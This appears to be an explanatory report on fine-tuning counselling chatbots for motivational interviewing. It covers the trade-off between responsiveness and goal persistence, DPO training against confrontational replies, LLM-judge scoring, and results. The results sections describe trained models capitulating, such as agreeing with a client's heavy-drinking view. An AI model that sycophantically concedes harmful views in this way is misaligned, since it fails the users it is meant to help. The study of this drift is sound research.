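# Responsiveness to the user and persistence toward a goal in fine-tuned dialogue models

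## What it means to respond to a user and to persist toward a goal

A dialogue model is a language model that reads the conversation so far and writes the next turn. Developers build some of these models for conversations with a purpose, such as completing a booking or helping someone drink less. *A Motivational Interviewing Chatbot With Generative Reflections*, for example, describes a system meant to make smokers more ready to quit. Developers usually start with a general assistant that has already learned to follow instructions, called the base model, and train it further on the behaviour the task requires. This further training is called fine-tuning.

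Responsiveness is how much a reply addresses what the user has just felt, said or objected to. Goal persistence (GP) is how well a reply keeps the conversation directed at its stated goal. A developer would like both, but training for responsiveness can weaken persistence, as Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) found in *Rolling With Resistance* when they trained counselling models to be less pushy.

A constructed exchange illustrates the two qualities. A few minutes into a session with a counselling assistant, a client who has come to cut down on smoking says, "Honestly, it's not really a problem. I have maybe ten a day, and half the people I work with smoke more than that." The table gives four possible replies, also constructed, under the names that Chen and colleagues use.

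| Kind of reply | Constructed reply | Goal persistence | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling with resistance | "Next to the people you work with, ten a day doesn't feel like much, and what you do about it is up to you. You did come in to talk about cutting down, though. What got you thinking about that?" | High | High |
| Capitulation | "Next to the people you work with, ten a day feels pretty ordinary, and what you do about it is your business. Let's leave the smoking there. How's the job going?" | Low | High |
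| Confrontation | "Ten a day is a problem, whatever your colleagues smoke. You need to pick a quit date this week, before your lungs get any worse." | High | Low |
| Collapse | "That sounds really hard, and I'm sorry you're going through it. Anyway, any plans for the weekend?" | Low | Low |

The capitulating reply is as responsive as the one that rolls with resistance. It picks up the comparison with colleagues and leaves the decision with the client, but drops the subject the client came to discuss. The confronting reply stays on that subject but overrides everything the client has just said. Collapse is warm in tone but unresponsive, because it offers sympathy for a difficulty the client has denied having.

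A reply can be both responsive and persistent, or neither, as the rows other than capitulation and confrontation show. A gain in one quality therefore need not be a loss in the other. Chen and colleagues treat goal persistence as a measure of direction, not pushiness, so a gentle open question can keep the goal in view as fully as a lecture does. Their measure of responsiveness, relational attunement (RA), covers how accurately a reply responds to the client's position and how well it respects the client's freedom to choose, but not whether it agrees with the client.

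One pair of replies from the training data shows that a reply can persist toward a goal without being attuned to the user. In both cases, the client does not know where to begin. The first reply acknowledges how overwhelming that feels and asks what seems most important right now. The second tells the client to set a quit date within a week or two and to look into an inpatient programme. On a scale from 0 to 3, both replies scored 3 for goal persistence, but the first scored 3 for attunement and the second scored 0.

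In everyday speech, people use "directive" for both things at once, which obscures the distinction. *Toward systematic integration between self-determination theory and motivational interviewing* separates two senses of the word. Directive counselling can mean coercion, the opposite of supporting the client's autonomy. It can also mean providing structure, such as information, help and the teaching of skills, which is the opposite of a laissez-faire style that leaves clients to manage alone. A counsellor can therefore give a conversation a great deal of direction without coercing the client.

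### Why motivational interviewing is the clearest test case

Motivational interviewing (MI) is a counselling style that helps people change by working with their mixed feelings instead of arguing against them. The psychologist William Miller published the first description of it in 1983, after a surprising result in a trial of behavioural treatments for drinking. The treatments produced similar results, but some therapists' clients did better than others'. In *The evolution of motivational interviewing*, Miller (2023) recalls that a therapist's skill in empathy accounted for two-thirds of the variation in how much clients were drinking six months later. The trial had only nine therapists, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but the finding led Miller to look at how counsellors talk.

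The mixed feelings show up in what clients say. Change talk is speech in favour of changing ("I have to stop drinking"), and sustain talk is speech in favour of leaving things as they are (the smoker's "it's not really a problem"). The two often occur in the same sentence, and Miller treats their ratio as a working measure of how divided a person is. More sustain talk in a session goes with poorer outcomes, according to SAMHSA's *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019), a US government guide for counsellors.

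Counsellors once called most of this resistance and treated it as an obstacle inside the client. Miller and his co-author Stephen Rollnick later rejected that idea, concluding that most "resistance" was simply sustain talk, one side of an ordinary ambivalence that the counsellor's replies can strengthen or weaken. People still use the phrase "rolling with resistance" to mean meeting an objection with understanding while keeping the goal open.

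SAMHSA gives an example, the double-sided reflection. A pregnant client says she knows she should quit smoking but has tried stopping all at once and found it too hard. The counsellor replies that the client is worried she won't manage to quit in one go, and that she wants her baby to be born healthy. The counsellor joins these two concerns, both the client's own, with "and" instead of "but", and puts the one that favours change last so that the client is more likely to respond to it.

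MI developed in opposition to confrontation. SAMHSA warns against the "righting reflex", the impulse to steer a person toward the correct choice, because a client who hears one side of the argument predictably takes the other. *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity Coding Manual 4.2.1* (Moyers, Manuel and Ernst, 2015), a manual for rating recorded sessions, classifies "Continuing to drink at these levels can really harm your liver" as persuasion, even though the statement is true and not rude. The same content falls into a different category if the client asked for the counsellor's opinion, or if the counsellor asked permission or made clear that the client may ignore it.

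Capitulation is harder to recognize as a failure because it looks like good listening. Moyers and colleagues give low marks on one of their scales to counsellors who dwell on the reasons against changing, even when they ask good open questions and reflect accurately. They also note that a session with little encouragement of change talk may still be highly empathic. There is experimental evidence that direction has an effect of its own. A popular exercise had clients explore the pros and cons of change evenly, and Miller reports that in trials with ambivalent people it tended to reduce their commitment to changing.

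Motivational interviewing (MI) is suited to testing responsiveness and persistence because the two can conflict during a session, and its practitioners recognise that a clinician can fail at either one. *From concepts to treatment* describes the task for clinicians who treat addiction as showing respect for a patient's sustain talk (arguments against change) without reinforcing it.

It also supplies a goal that the assistant has some right to pursue. SAMHSA writes, "It is not a change goal until the client says so," and the smoker in the constructed exchange came in to cut down. Dropping the subject therefore fails the client as well as whoever runs the service. Chen and colleagues think persistence in MI is legitimate for this reason, and they do not assume their findings apply to assistants whose goal someone else has set. That caution matters for sales and booking systems, where the company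 may want the outcome more than the user does.

Current models are also good enough at MI for the test to be informative. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026) gave ten models detailed instructions and had trained raters score their replies. All ten showed fair to good competence overall, and when two psychiatrists tried to tell the models' replies from a human expert's, they were right only 56% of the time. If further training makes a model worse at holding to the goal, it is unlikely to be because the model lacked the ability from the start.

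### How the training works

Three training methods produce most of the later evidence. All of them adjust the probabilities that a model assigns to possible replies.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects example replies and adjusts the model so that each becomes more probable in its context. A developer could train a counselling model this way on a few hundred replies that roll with resistance. The training data would contain only a good counsellor's replies, with no examples of capitulation or confrontation marked as mistakes.

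Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the model on scores instead of examples. The model writes a reply, the reply gets a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual source of the reward. People compare pairs of replies and mark the better one in each pair. A second network, the reward model, then learns to assign scores that predict their choices. This method assumes that the chance of preferring one reply to another depends only on the gap between their scores. With a gap of 1, there is a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring reply, and with a gap of 2, an 88% chance. A language model following a written rubric can make the comparisons instead of people.

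The model then trains toward this objective:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ is a reply and $r(x,y)$ is its reward. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage. The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the frozen copy. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the model's probabilities have shifted, and $\beta$ sets how large the penalty is per unit of shift. Without the penalty, the model could drift toward kinds of reply that the reward model wasn't trained to score, or give the same high-scoring reply to everything.

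Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model and without generating replies during training. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the objective has an exact solution. The best possible model takes each reply's probability under the reference model, multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and rescales so that the probabilities again add up to one. Read backwards, this means that a model's probabilities reveal the reward it is acting on. Apart from a term that is the same for every reply in a given context, the reward of a reply equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more probable the reply has become since the reference model. The common term cancels when two replies are compared, so pairs of replies can train the model directly. Write $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the factor by which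 a reply has become more probable than it was in the reference model. The quantity to minimise is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

The preferred reply is $y_w$ and the rejected one is $y_l$. Subtracting $\log \rho(y_l)$ from $\log \rho(y_w)$ gives the preferred reply's gain over the rejected one since the reference model, and $\beta$ scales that gain. The logistic function $\sigma$ converts the result into the implied probability that a judge would prefer $y_w$. The negative logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is small, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all the pairs. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly get the most weight in each update. The loss depends only on the relative gain, so it can fall even if both replies become less probable, provided that the rejected one falls further.

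A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the base model to satisfy the same preferences. Suppose training continues on one pair until the implied chance of preferring $y_w$ reaches two-thirds. The probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one must then have grown by a factor of $2^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.5$, the main setting in the experiments of Chen and colleagues, that factor is 4. With $\beta = 0.05$, the lowest value they tried, it is about a million. The factor can be this large because the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its words, so a shift of about a third on each of fifty words is enough.

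The source of the pairs also matters. An on-policy reply is one sampled from the model being trained, rather than written by a person or another model. Chen and colleagues took failures from the model's own output because making a reply less probable changes little if the model would hardly ever have produced it.

### What a reward for one quality leaves open

Suppose a reward gives 1 to every responsive reply and 0 to every other reply. Capitulation and rolling with resistance both receive 1. The exact solution multiplies their base probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same as before training, and both become more common as confrontation becomes less common. The table shows the results for two invented base models with $\beta = 0.5$, as percentages of replies.

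| | Model A, before | Model A, after | Model B, before | Model B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling with resistance | 30 | 53 | 45 | 79 |
| Capitulation | 20 | 35 | 5 | 9 |
| Confrontation | 45 | 11 | 45 | 11 |
| Collapse | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| **All responsive replies** | 50 | 88 | 50 | 88 |
| **All replies that keep the goal** | 75 | 64 | 90 | 90 |

Responsiveness rises by the same amount in both models, but goal persistence drops by eleven points in model A and does not change in model B. Both models had the same reward, which included no term for persistence. The effect on persistence depended on what each model tended to do when it was not confronting the user. A reward for persistence alone would similarly fail to control responsiveness, since it would raise both confrontation and rolling with resistance.

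Real training can't adjust the four kinds of reply as independently as this arithmetic assumes, because a network learns phrasings and habits that they share. For example, a client may find "Have you thought about how it affects your health?" pushy, and training that discourages the question for that reason also removes a way of keeping the conversation on the subject. How often that happens, and how much harm it does, are questions for experiment.

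A developer who wants both qualities has to reward both, but improving one may worsen the other. The standard way to describe this trade-off is the Pareto frontier. An option is on the frontier if no other available option is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Suppose model A scores 80 on persistence and 60 on responsiveness, model B scores 70 and 75, and model C scores 65 and 70. Model C is off the frontier because B beats it on both measures, while choosing between A and B means giving up some of one quality for more of the other. A new model scoring 80 and 75 would push the frontier outward and make that sacrifice unnecessary.

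There are three views on whether and why persistence falls as responsiveness rises. The first is that one-sided training causes the loss by penalising pushy replies without rewarding the model for pursuing the goal. The second is that the two aims conflict in conversation whatever the training, because a turn used to address the user's feelings or objections does not advance the task. The third is that both qualities can rise together if the training rewards both.

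## How the two qualities are scored separately

Testing these views requires separate scores for persistence and responsiveness. A single score for overall quality would stay the same if a reply became less persistent but more responsive by the same amount. Counselling researchers faced a similar problem when they built an instrument for rating human counsellors, and Chen and colleagues based their scores for language models on that instrument.

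### The instrument for rating human counsellors

The Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI) is a procedure for judging how well a counsellor practises motivational interviewing. A trained rater listens to about twenty minutes of a recorded session, ideally picked at random. The rater must know the client's change goal beforehand to judge whether the counsellor is working toward it. The rater counts particular behaviours, such as questions, reflections and confrontations, and gives the whole segment four scores from 1 to 5, starting each at 3 and moving it up or down.

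| Scale | Group | What earns a 1 | What earns a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivating change talk | Technical | No explicit attention to what the client says in favour of changing | A marked, consistent effort to strengthen it |
| Softening sustain talk | Technical | Replies that keep drawing out arguments for the status quo | A marked, consistent effort to reduce their depth or momentum |
| Partnership | Relational | Acting as the expert for most of the session | Sharing power, so that the client substantially shapes the session |
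| Empathy | Relational | Little or no attention to the client's perspective | Understanding even what the client means but has not yet said |

Moyers and colleagues average the marks within each group. Suppose a counsellor gets 2 for cultivating change talk, 3 for softening sustain talk, 4 for partnership and 5 for empathy. The technical score is then 2.5 and the relational score is 4.5. The suggested minimums for fair practice are 3 for technical and 3.5 for relational, so this counsellor meets only the relational minimum. Both minimums come from expert opinion, not from data on which sessions help clients.

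The MITI's empathy score measures how well the counsellor understands the client's point of view and conveys that understanding. It leaves out warmth, sympathy and support, so a kind remark that misreads the client does little to raise the score.

Moyers and colleagues write that there is "frequently" a trade-off between the two groups of scales. In their example, a training tape, the counsellor's first twelve responses seem to acknowledge sustain talk, which then increases. Later in the session, after establishing a partnership, the counsellor softens sustain talk very well. Raters score the pattern of the whole session, so they count the early responses as part of a longer effort, whereas scoring each response separately might make the counsellor appear to be giving up.

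Trained raters do not always agree. The two raters who scored models for Jha and colleagues reached good to excellent agreement on most measures, but not on rare behaviours such as seeking collaboration. *Testing implementation support for evidence-based programs in community settings*, a randomised trial, left whole-session scores out of its analysis because agreement on them was too low, and relied on the behaviour counts instead.

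### A rubric for single replies

Chen and colleagues needed to score a single reply rather than twenty minutes of conversation, so they wrote two scales from 0 to 3 for judging a counsellor's answer to a client who has just voiced sustain talk.

| Score | Goal persistence (GP) | Relational attunement (RA) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Abandons the goal: agrees that change is unnecessary, accepts a harmful view as simply correct, or changes the subject | Opposes the client: argues, warns, moralises, or gives orders or advice without permission |
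| 1 | Drifts: offers reassurance or filler with no link to the goal | Misses the client: offers generic empathy or ignores what the client said |
| 2 | Keeps the subject of change alive | Reflects the client's stated position accurately and without judgement |
| 3 | Keeps it alive and opens a concrete next step, such as a specific question | Reflects the feeling beneath the stated position, or explicitly honours the client's freedom to choose |

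A score of 2 or 3 on either scale counts as high. Dividing both scales into high and low gives the four kinds of reply: rolling with resistance, capitulation, confrontation and collapse.

Two replies from the training data to a client attached to a morning coffee show how the scoring works. The first says the coffee is "about a lot more than just the caffeine" and describes it as an experience the client values and looks forward to. The second calls the ritual meaningful and comforting, tells the client there is nothing wrong with enjoying it, and suggests leaving it alone.

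For GP, the judge checks in order whether the reply abandons the goal, whether specific words in it continue the subject, and whether it also opens a next step. The reply that suggests leaving the coffee alone abandons the goal, so it scores 0. The reply about more than caffeine still discusses the habit, so it scores at least 2, and it stays at 2 because it contains no question or proposal. Both replies scored 3 on RA because both pick up what the coffee means to the client and the scale does not measure agreement. The reply about more than caffeine therefore counts as rolling with resistance, and the one that suggests leaving the coffee alone counts as capitulation.

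The GP score of 2 is generous. The reply mentions the coffee but gives no reason to change, and it dwells on what the client would lose. A human counsellor who often reflected the benefits of the status quo would score about 2 out of 5 for softening sustain talk. A reply can therefore pass the GP cutoff with only a weak connection to the goal.

GP also differs from the MITI's technical score in how it treats argument. A counsellor who supplies reasons for change instead of drawing them from the client gets the lowest mark for cultivating change talk, but a model that lectures a client about the same reasons can score 3 on GP. GP is closer to direction, a scale from an earlier version of the MITI that is not among the current four. *Revised Global Scales* (Moyers, Martin and colleagues, 2010) defines direction as the degree to which a counsellor keeps the session focused on the target behaviour,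 and warns that a high score does not necessarily mean better MI. A domineering counsellor who never lets the subject drop scores high on direction too. Likewise, a high GP score indicates good counselling only when RA is also high.

### Getting two judges to agree

Chen and colleagues had 4,909 candidate replies to score, so they used a language model as the judge. To check whether the scores depended on the model, they had a second judge from a different model family score a sample of the replies.

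With the original wording of the GP scale, the two judges often disagreed about whether a reply should score 1 or 2. A reply scored 1 if it drifted passively and 2 if it maintained direction "implicitly", and one judge was consistently harsher in telling these apart. Chen and colleagues rewrote the scale so that a judge could give 2 or more only after quoting words from the reply that refer to the change goal, reflect mixed feelings about it or invite the client to explore it. "That sounds really hard" contains no such words, so it can't score above 1, however warm it is.

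They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement two judges would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of replies on which the judges agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each judge uses each label. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, chance agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value. If each judge places half the replies above the boundary, they would agree on half of them by chance, so agreeing on two-thirds gives a kappa of 0.33 and agreeing on 80% gives 0.60.

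Chen and colleagues report values of 0.33 for the GP boundary with the original wording and 0.60 with the new wording. Weighted kappa, which uses all four levels and gives less weight to small disagreements than to large ones, rose from 0.45 to 0.73. The final figure for RA was 0.74.

The new GP wording may not account for all of the improvement, because the two wordings were tested on different pools of replies. The researchers tested the original wording on 310 replies, drawn before they had added samples from the models they were going to train, and the new wording on 491 replies from the enlarged pool. The RA scale did not change between the two tests, yet its weighted kappa fell from 0.86 to 0.74. If the enlarged pool was harder to score on both scales, the new GP wording helped more than it appears to have. If the pool was harder to score only on RA, the wording helped less. Scoring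 one pool with both wordings would separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the pool.

### From scores to win-rates

The rubric left little room for improvement in the models Chen and colleagues wanted to study. On 142 test conversations, the base version of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, averaged 2.92 out of 3 for GP and 2.25 for RA. It rolled with resistance in 85% of its replies. After training, the model's wording was visibly different, but its average scores hardly changed.

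Chen and colleagues therefore compared replies directly. A judge model sees the trained model's reply and the base model's reply to the same client, unlabeled and in random order. It decides which reply better "keeps the session's goal alive", or declares a tie. In a separate comparison, it decides which reply better "honors the client's autonomy". To keep any model from grading its own work, they used three unrelated model families: one to write the scripted replies, one to score the training data and one to make these comparisons.

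The autonomy question is narrower than the RA scale, which also covers accurate understanding of the client's position. A model might win more of these comparisons by adding "that's up to you" to its replies, without understanding clients any better.

A win-rate summarises the comparisons, with each tie counted as half a win. For one run of Qwen3-8B trained against confrontation, the GP comparisons produced 42 wins, 24 ties and 76 losses:

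$$\text{win-rate} = \frac{42 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 24}{142} = \frac{54}{142} \approx 0.380$$

Parity with the base model would be 0.5. The 95% interval runs from 0.305 to 0.462, so the shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance.

Counting ties as half a win moves the win-rate toward 0.5, which matters when ties are common. A comparison involving Llama-3.1-8B, another small open-weight model, produced 17 wins, 89 ties and 36 losses. The win-rate is 0.433, and its interval includes 0.5. A test that excludes ties compares only the 17 wins with the 36 losses, and a gap that large would arise by chance about once in a hundred times. Chen and colleagues report both results and describe the effect as a small drift.

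A win-rate measures how often one reply beats another, but not by how much. In the Qwen3 run, 76 of the trained model's replies lost the comparison, but average GP fell only from 2.923 before training to 2.915 after it. Over 142 replies, that is a drop from 415 points to 414, out of a possible 426. The trained model's replies were only 12 points short of the maximum, so at most 12 of them scored below 3. At least 64 of the 76 losing replies therefore had full marks for persistence.

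The mismatch more likely comes from the coarseness of the scale than from the compression of scores near the top, which is the explanation Chen and colleagues give. Compression can hide an improvement, but a model that starts at 2.92 has plenty of room to fall. On a coarse scale, a pointed question about drinking and a vague one can both count as a concrete next step and score 3, while a judge comparing them side by side can still prefer the pointed one. If this is right, a win-rate of 0.380 means that the trained model was often somewhat less persistent than its base model, not that it had stopped pursuing the goal.

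### Checks against human judgement

Two language models can agree on a score and both be wrong, so the scores need to be checked against human labels. The main source of these labels is AnnoMI, a set of 133 transcribed counselling conversations. The conversations come from professionally produced demonstration videos, and therapists labelled what the counsellor and client were doing in each utterance (*PhilHumans*, 2024).

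The RA scores are consistent with those labels. Among 389 real counsellor replies, the judge gave the highest average RA to reflections (1.78), followed by open questions (1.59), information-giving (1.30) and everything else (1.11). MI theory predicts that order, and the judge was not given the labels.

AnnoMI also divides its sessions into good and poor examples of MI. Chen and colleagues compared 120 counsellor replies to clients' sustain talk in the good sessions with 59 in the poor ones.

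| | Good sessions | Poor sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Average RA | 1.56 | 0.49 |
| Average GP | 1.66 | 1.95 |

Replies from the good sessions score much higher on RA. If one reply is drawn at random from each group, the good session's reply is 71 percentage points more likely to have the higher RA than the lower. GP is slightly lower in the good sessions, which fits a counsellor in the other group who stays on the subject by arguing about it.

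This was an easy test for RA. Chen and colleagues call the sessions "expert-rated", but *Consistent Client Simulation for Motivational Interviewing-based Counseling* (2025) reports that the quality labels come from the videos' titles and descriptions. Actors perform the sessions, and a video made to demonstrate bad counselling is likely to make the faults obvious. In *MIThinker*, Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) report that 82.4% of counsellors' replies were consistent with MI in the good sessions and 40.5% in the poor ones, a far larger difference than there is between two versions of a competent model.

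GP has not passed even an easy test of this kind. The comparison shows that GP measures something other than RA, but not that it identifies counsellors who keep a session focused on its goal. To show that, the researchers would need sessions in which a warm counsellor strays from the goal, but in most of AnnoMI's poor sessions the counsellor seems to pursue the goal without warmth.

The two scales were also almost uncorrelated across the judged replies (-0.07), so a judge who knew a reply's RA score would learn almost nothing about its GP score. This rules out that the judge simply gave good replies high marks on both scales. The correlation is weaker evidence of how the qualities go together in ordinary conversation, because the pool included replies deliberately written to capitulate or confront. In the earlier pool, the correlation was -0.26.

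Chen and colleagues also asked three people with two years of counselling training to score 96 replies without knowing where they came from. Two read the English originals and one read a Chinese translation. The table gives kappas for these scores, weighted by squared distance, so confusing a 0 with a 3 counts nine times as heavily as confusing a 2 with a 3.

| Agreement between | GP | RA |
|---|---|---|
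| Two coders, averaged over the three pairs | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| The judge and the median of the coders | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Two language-model judges, on a separate sample | 0.73 | 0.74 |

The low average agreement for GP comes mostly from one coder, who agreed with the other two slightly less than chance would produce (-0.18 and -0.08). Those two agreed well with each other (0.65). Translation can't explain the gap, since the outlying coder read the English text and agreed no better with the other English reader than with the third coder.

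People did better at comparing replies than at scoring them. On 50 pairs, the majority of the coders chose the same reply as the judge in 76% of decided cases for GP and 71% for RA. Guessing would match the judge about half the time. With so few pairs, the true rate for GP could plausibly be anywhere from about 63% to 86%, even if all 50 were decided. This is still the most relevant human check, because the main results rely on the same kind of comparison.

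### Whether the judge mistakes pushing for persistence

The outlying coder's GP scores averaged 2.02, while the other two coders' averaged 1.42 and 1.23. Chen and colleagues found that this coder gave high marks to assertive replies that pushed the agenda, and concluded that the coder had confused persistence with pushiness.

Pushing often keeps a conversation on its goal, so it is easy to mistake pushiness for persistence. The judge's instructions for the 0 to 3 scale explicitly warn against giving a lecture more credit than a gentle question that stays on the subject equally well.

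The pairwise question has no such warning. It is one line about which reply better keeps the goal alive, without the four levels or the requirement to quote. The confusion is also more likely to affect the result. A lecture and a gentle question can both score 3 on the scale, but in a comparison the judge has to choose between them or call a tie, and it might pick the more forceful reply.

If the judge counted pushing as persistence, it would distort the main finding about persistence. Training against confrontation is supposed to remove pushing, so the judge would record a loss of GP whenever the training worked, even if the model held to the goal as firmly as before. The judge gave full marks to at least 64 losing replies even though its instructions included the warning, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

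Several findings suggest that the confusion is only part of the explanation. Chen and colleagues counted replies containing directive phrases such as "you should" or "have you considered" before and after training against confrontation.

| Base model | Replies with a directive phrase, before | After | GP win-rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 31.0% | 22.1% | 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.8% | 6.8% | 0.39 |
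| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9% | 4.0% | 0.38 |

Qwen3-8B dropped far more of these phrases than the other models did, but the losses were almost identical. If the judge mainly rewarded pushing, it should have found a much larger loss in Qwen3-8B. However, the list of 24 phrases catches only some kinds of pushing. In a separate sample, the scoring judge classed 60% of Qwen2.5-7B's replies as confrontational, so much of that model's pushing must take other forms.

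A model that was instructed rather than trained provides another check. Chen and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to reflect the client's position without arguing, and its autonomy win-rate rose to 0.81. Its GP win-rate was 0.45, with an interval that includes parity. If the judge equated force with persistence, a model that had stopped arguing should have lost by more. However, the instruction also told the model to keep the session's direction open, which may have made up for some of the missing force.

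Some of the losses are plain from the replies. One client says they don't drink a lot of beers in a row, just five or six over the whole evening. The base model replies that this can still be binge drinking and asks how the client feels about that. The trained model calls it a good point and agrees that the way of drinking matters more than the total. Whatever one thinks of the base model's tone, the trained model's reply leaves out the concern about binge drinking. The judge gave that reply a GP of 2, although the rubric assigns 0 to a reply that accepts a harmful view as simply correct. Scores on the 0 to 3 scale can therefore fail to reflect real losses, which weakens the case for trusting full marks over the comparisons.

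The human coders' votes also offer some reassurance, because the majority usually agreed with the judge and majority voting limits the influence of the one coder who rewarded pushing. Together, the evidence makes it likely that at least part of the measured loss is a real loss of direction, though how much is unknown. Chen and colleagues have released the replies and a record of every comparison, so anyone could add the missing warning to the pairwise question and rerun the comparisons. A more direct test would use pairs in which both replies score 3 for GP but only one lectures; a judge that applied the distinction correctly would rate most of those pairs as ties.

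## The case that training against pushiness weakens persistence

A developer who finds a counselling model too pushy can collect its pushy replies, pair each with a better one, and train the model to prefer the better one. Chen and colleagues tested how this training affects goal persistence. They also ran the opposite training, which penalised replies that gave in to the user, to see whether the effect depends on which failure the developer penalises.

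### The design of the experiment

Chen and colleagues took their conversations from AnnoMI, a collection of transcribed counselling demonstrations. They cut the transcripts at points where the client had just voiced sustain talk (arguments against changing) and kept between 4 and 12 of the preceding turns, which gave 452 contexts. They told the model the topic and what the client had come in to discuss, and asked it to reply in one to four sentences. The prompt did not mention motivational interviewing.

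A client's message counted as sustain talk if at least half of its annotators labelled it that way, but most transcripts had only one annotator. According to *Creation, Analysis and Evaluation of AnnoMI, a Dataset of Expert-Annotated Counselling Dialogues* (2023), ten practitioners labelled seven shared transcripts, and one practitioner labelled each of the other 126. Some of the 452 clients may therefore not be resisting at all. Such errors probably matter little here, because the trained and base models answer the same messages, so a wrong label is more likely to blur a difference between them than to create one.

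The researchers divided the contexts by topic before generating any replies. They used 298 contexts from 31 topics for training, 142 contexts from 9 other topics for testing, and another 12 contexts for development. A model therefore could not do well on the test by repeating what it had learned to say about a particular habit.

They then gathered candidate replies from the counsellors in the good sessions, a model instructed to practise MI well, the same model playing a conflict-avoidant or an overbearing counsellor, and the models they planned to train. A separate judge model scored every candidate.

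In every training pair, the preferred reply scores high on both GP and RA. The sets draw on the same pool of preferred replies but differ in the kind of reply that is rejected. For Qwen3-8B, the rejected reply is a confrontation in one set of 527 pairs and a capitulation in another set of 499. The two replies in a pair are of similar length, so the model can't satisfy the preference just by writing less. Chen and colleagues also made mixed sets, in which a fraction $\lambda$ of the rejected replies are confrontations. Training penalises only capitulation at $\lambda = 0$ and only confrontation at $\lambda = 1$.

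They trained three base models with DPO: Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Before training, they sampled replies from each model to see which failures it was prone to.

| Base model | Confrontation | Capitulation | Collapse | Rolling with resistance | Replies sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 34.8% | 8.5% | 4.4% | 51.5% | 1,808 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4% | 3.4% | 5.5% | 30.6% | 235 |
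| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 7.2% | 13.7% | 54.7% | 1,797 |

All three models confront far more often than they capitulate. The plain prompt partly explains these rates. When Jha and colleagues gave ten other models detailed instructions for motivational interviewing (MI), their raters found no confrontation, unrequested persuasion or other behaviour that MI rules out.

### What happened to the models

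Training against confrontation lowered goal persistence in all three models. The table gives each model's win-rate against its own base version, pooled over three training runs that differ only in random seed. A win-rate of 0.5 means parity, and the brackets show 95% intervals.

| Base model | GP win-rate | RA win-rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.400 (0.355 to 0.447) | 0.607 (0.560 to 0.652) |
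| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.387 (0.342 to 0.434) | 0.511 (0.463 to 0.558) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.377 (0.332 to 0.424) | 0.553 (0.505 to 0.599) |

The drop in persistence is the study's firmest result. On Qwen3-8B, the trained model lost about eight GP comparisons for every five it won. GP fell below parity in all nine runs, and eight of the shortfalls were statistically significant without pooling.

The gain in attunement is less consistent. Qwen3-8B improved clearly. Qwen2.5-7B lost persistence without measurably improving in attunement, although it was the most confrontational of the three models and so had the most to gain. The improvement on Llama-3.1-8B is significant only when its three runs are pooled, and the pooled interval was calculated as if all 426 comparisons were independent, when they cover the same 142 clients three times.

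These are shifts in relative preference. Qwen3-8B's average GP score barely moved, so the result supports the claim that training weakened the model's pursuit of the goal, but not that the model abandoned it.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the gain in attunement with a client who says their habits seem normal for university students. The base model's reply asks whether the client has ever thought about the effect on their health, relationships or schoolwork, and the judge gives it an RA of 1. The trained model's reply says that it's okay if the client isn't concerned and that it's good they are talking about it, and it gets a 3. Chen and colleagues illustrate the loss of persistence with the client who has five or six beers over an evening. The trained model's reply to this client leaves out the base model's concern about binge drinking and agrees with the client's point instead.

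In both conversations, the trained model stopped raising a possible consequence of the habit and accepted the client's position. With the student, this came across as respect for their freedom to choose, but with the drinker, the model conceded a point that the counsellor had good reason to keep open.

Counts of stock phrases across the whole test set show a similar change for Qwen3-8B. Training mainly removed pushes from this model's wording. The share of replies with a directive phrase fell by about nine percentage points, while phrases that concede or give permission, such as "that's okay" or "up to you", rose only from 9.9% to 11.3%, and reflective phrases from 42.2% to 43.9%.

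The other two models changed in different ways. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of replies containing reflective phrases rose from 54.2% to 66.2%, while replies became 13% shorter. Qwen2.5-7B barely changed on any of the counts, so the phrase lists don't capture whatever weakened its persistence.

### Varying the penalty

If the penalty on confrontation causes the loss, a larger penalty should cause a larger loss. Chen and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B by training at five values of $\lambda$. The table shows the runs that share one random seed.

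| Share of rejected replies that are confrontations ($\lambda$) | GP win-rate | RA win-rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.518 | 0.532 |
| 0.25 | 0.458 | 0.528 |
| 0.50 | 0.423 | 0.577 |
| 0.75 | 0.408 | 0.595 |
| 1 | 0.380 | 0.606 |

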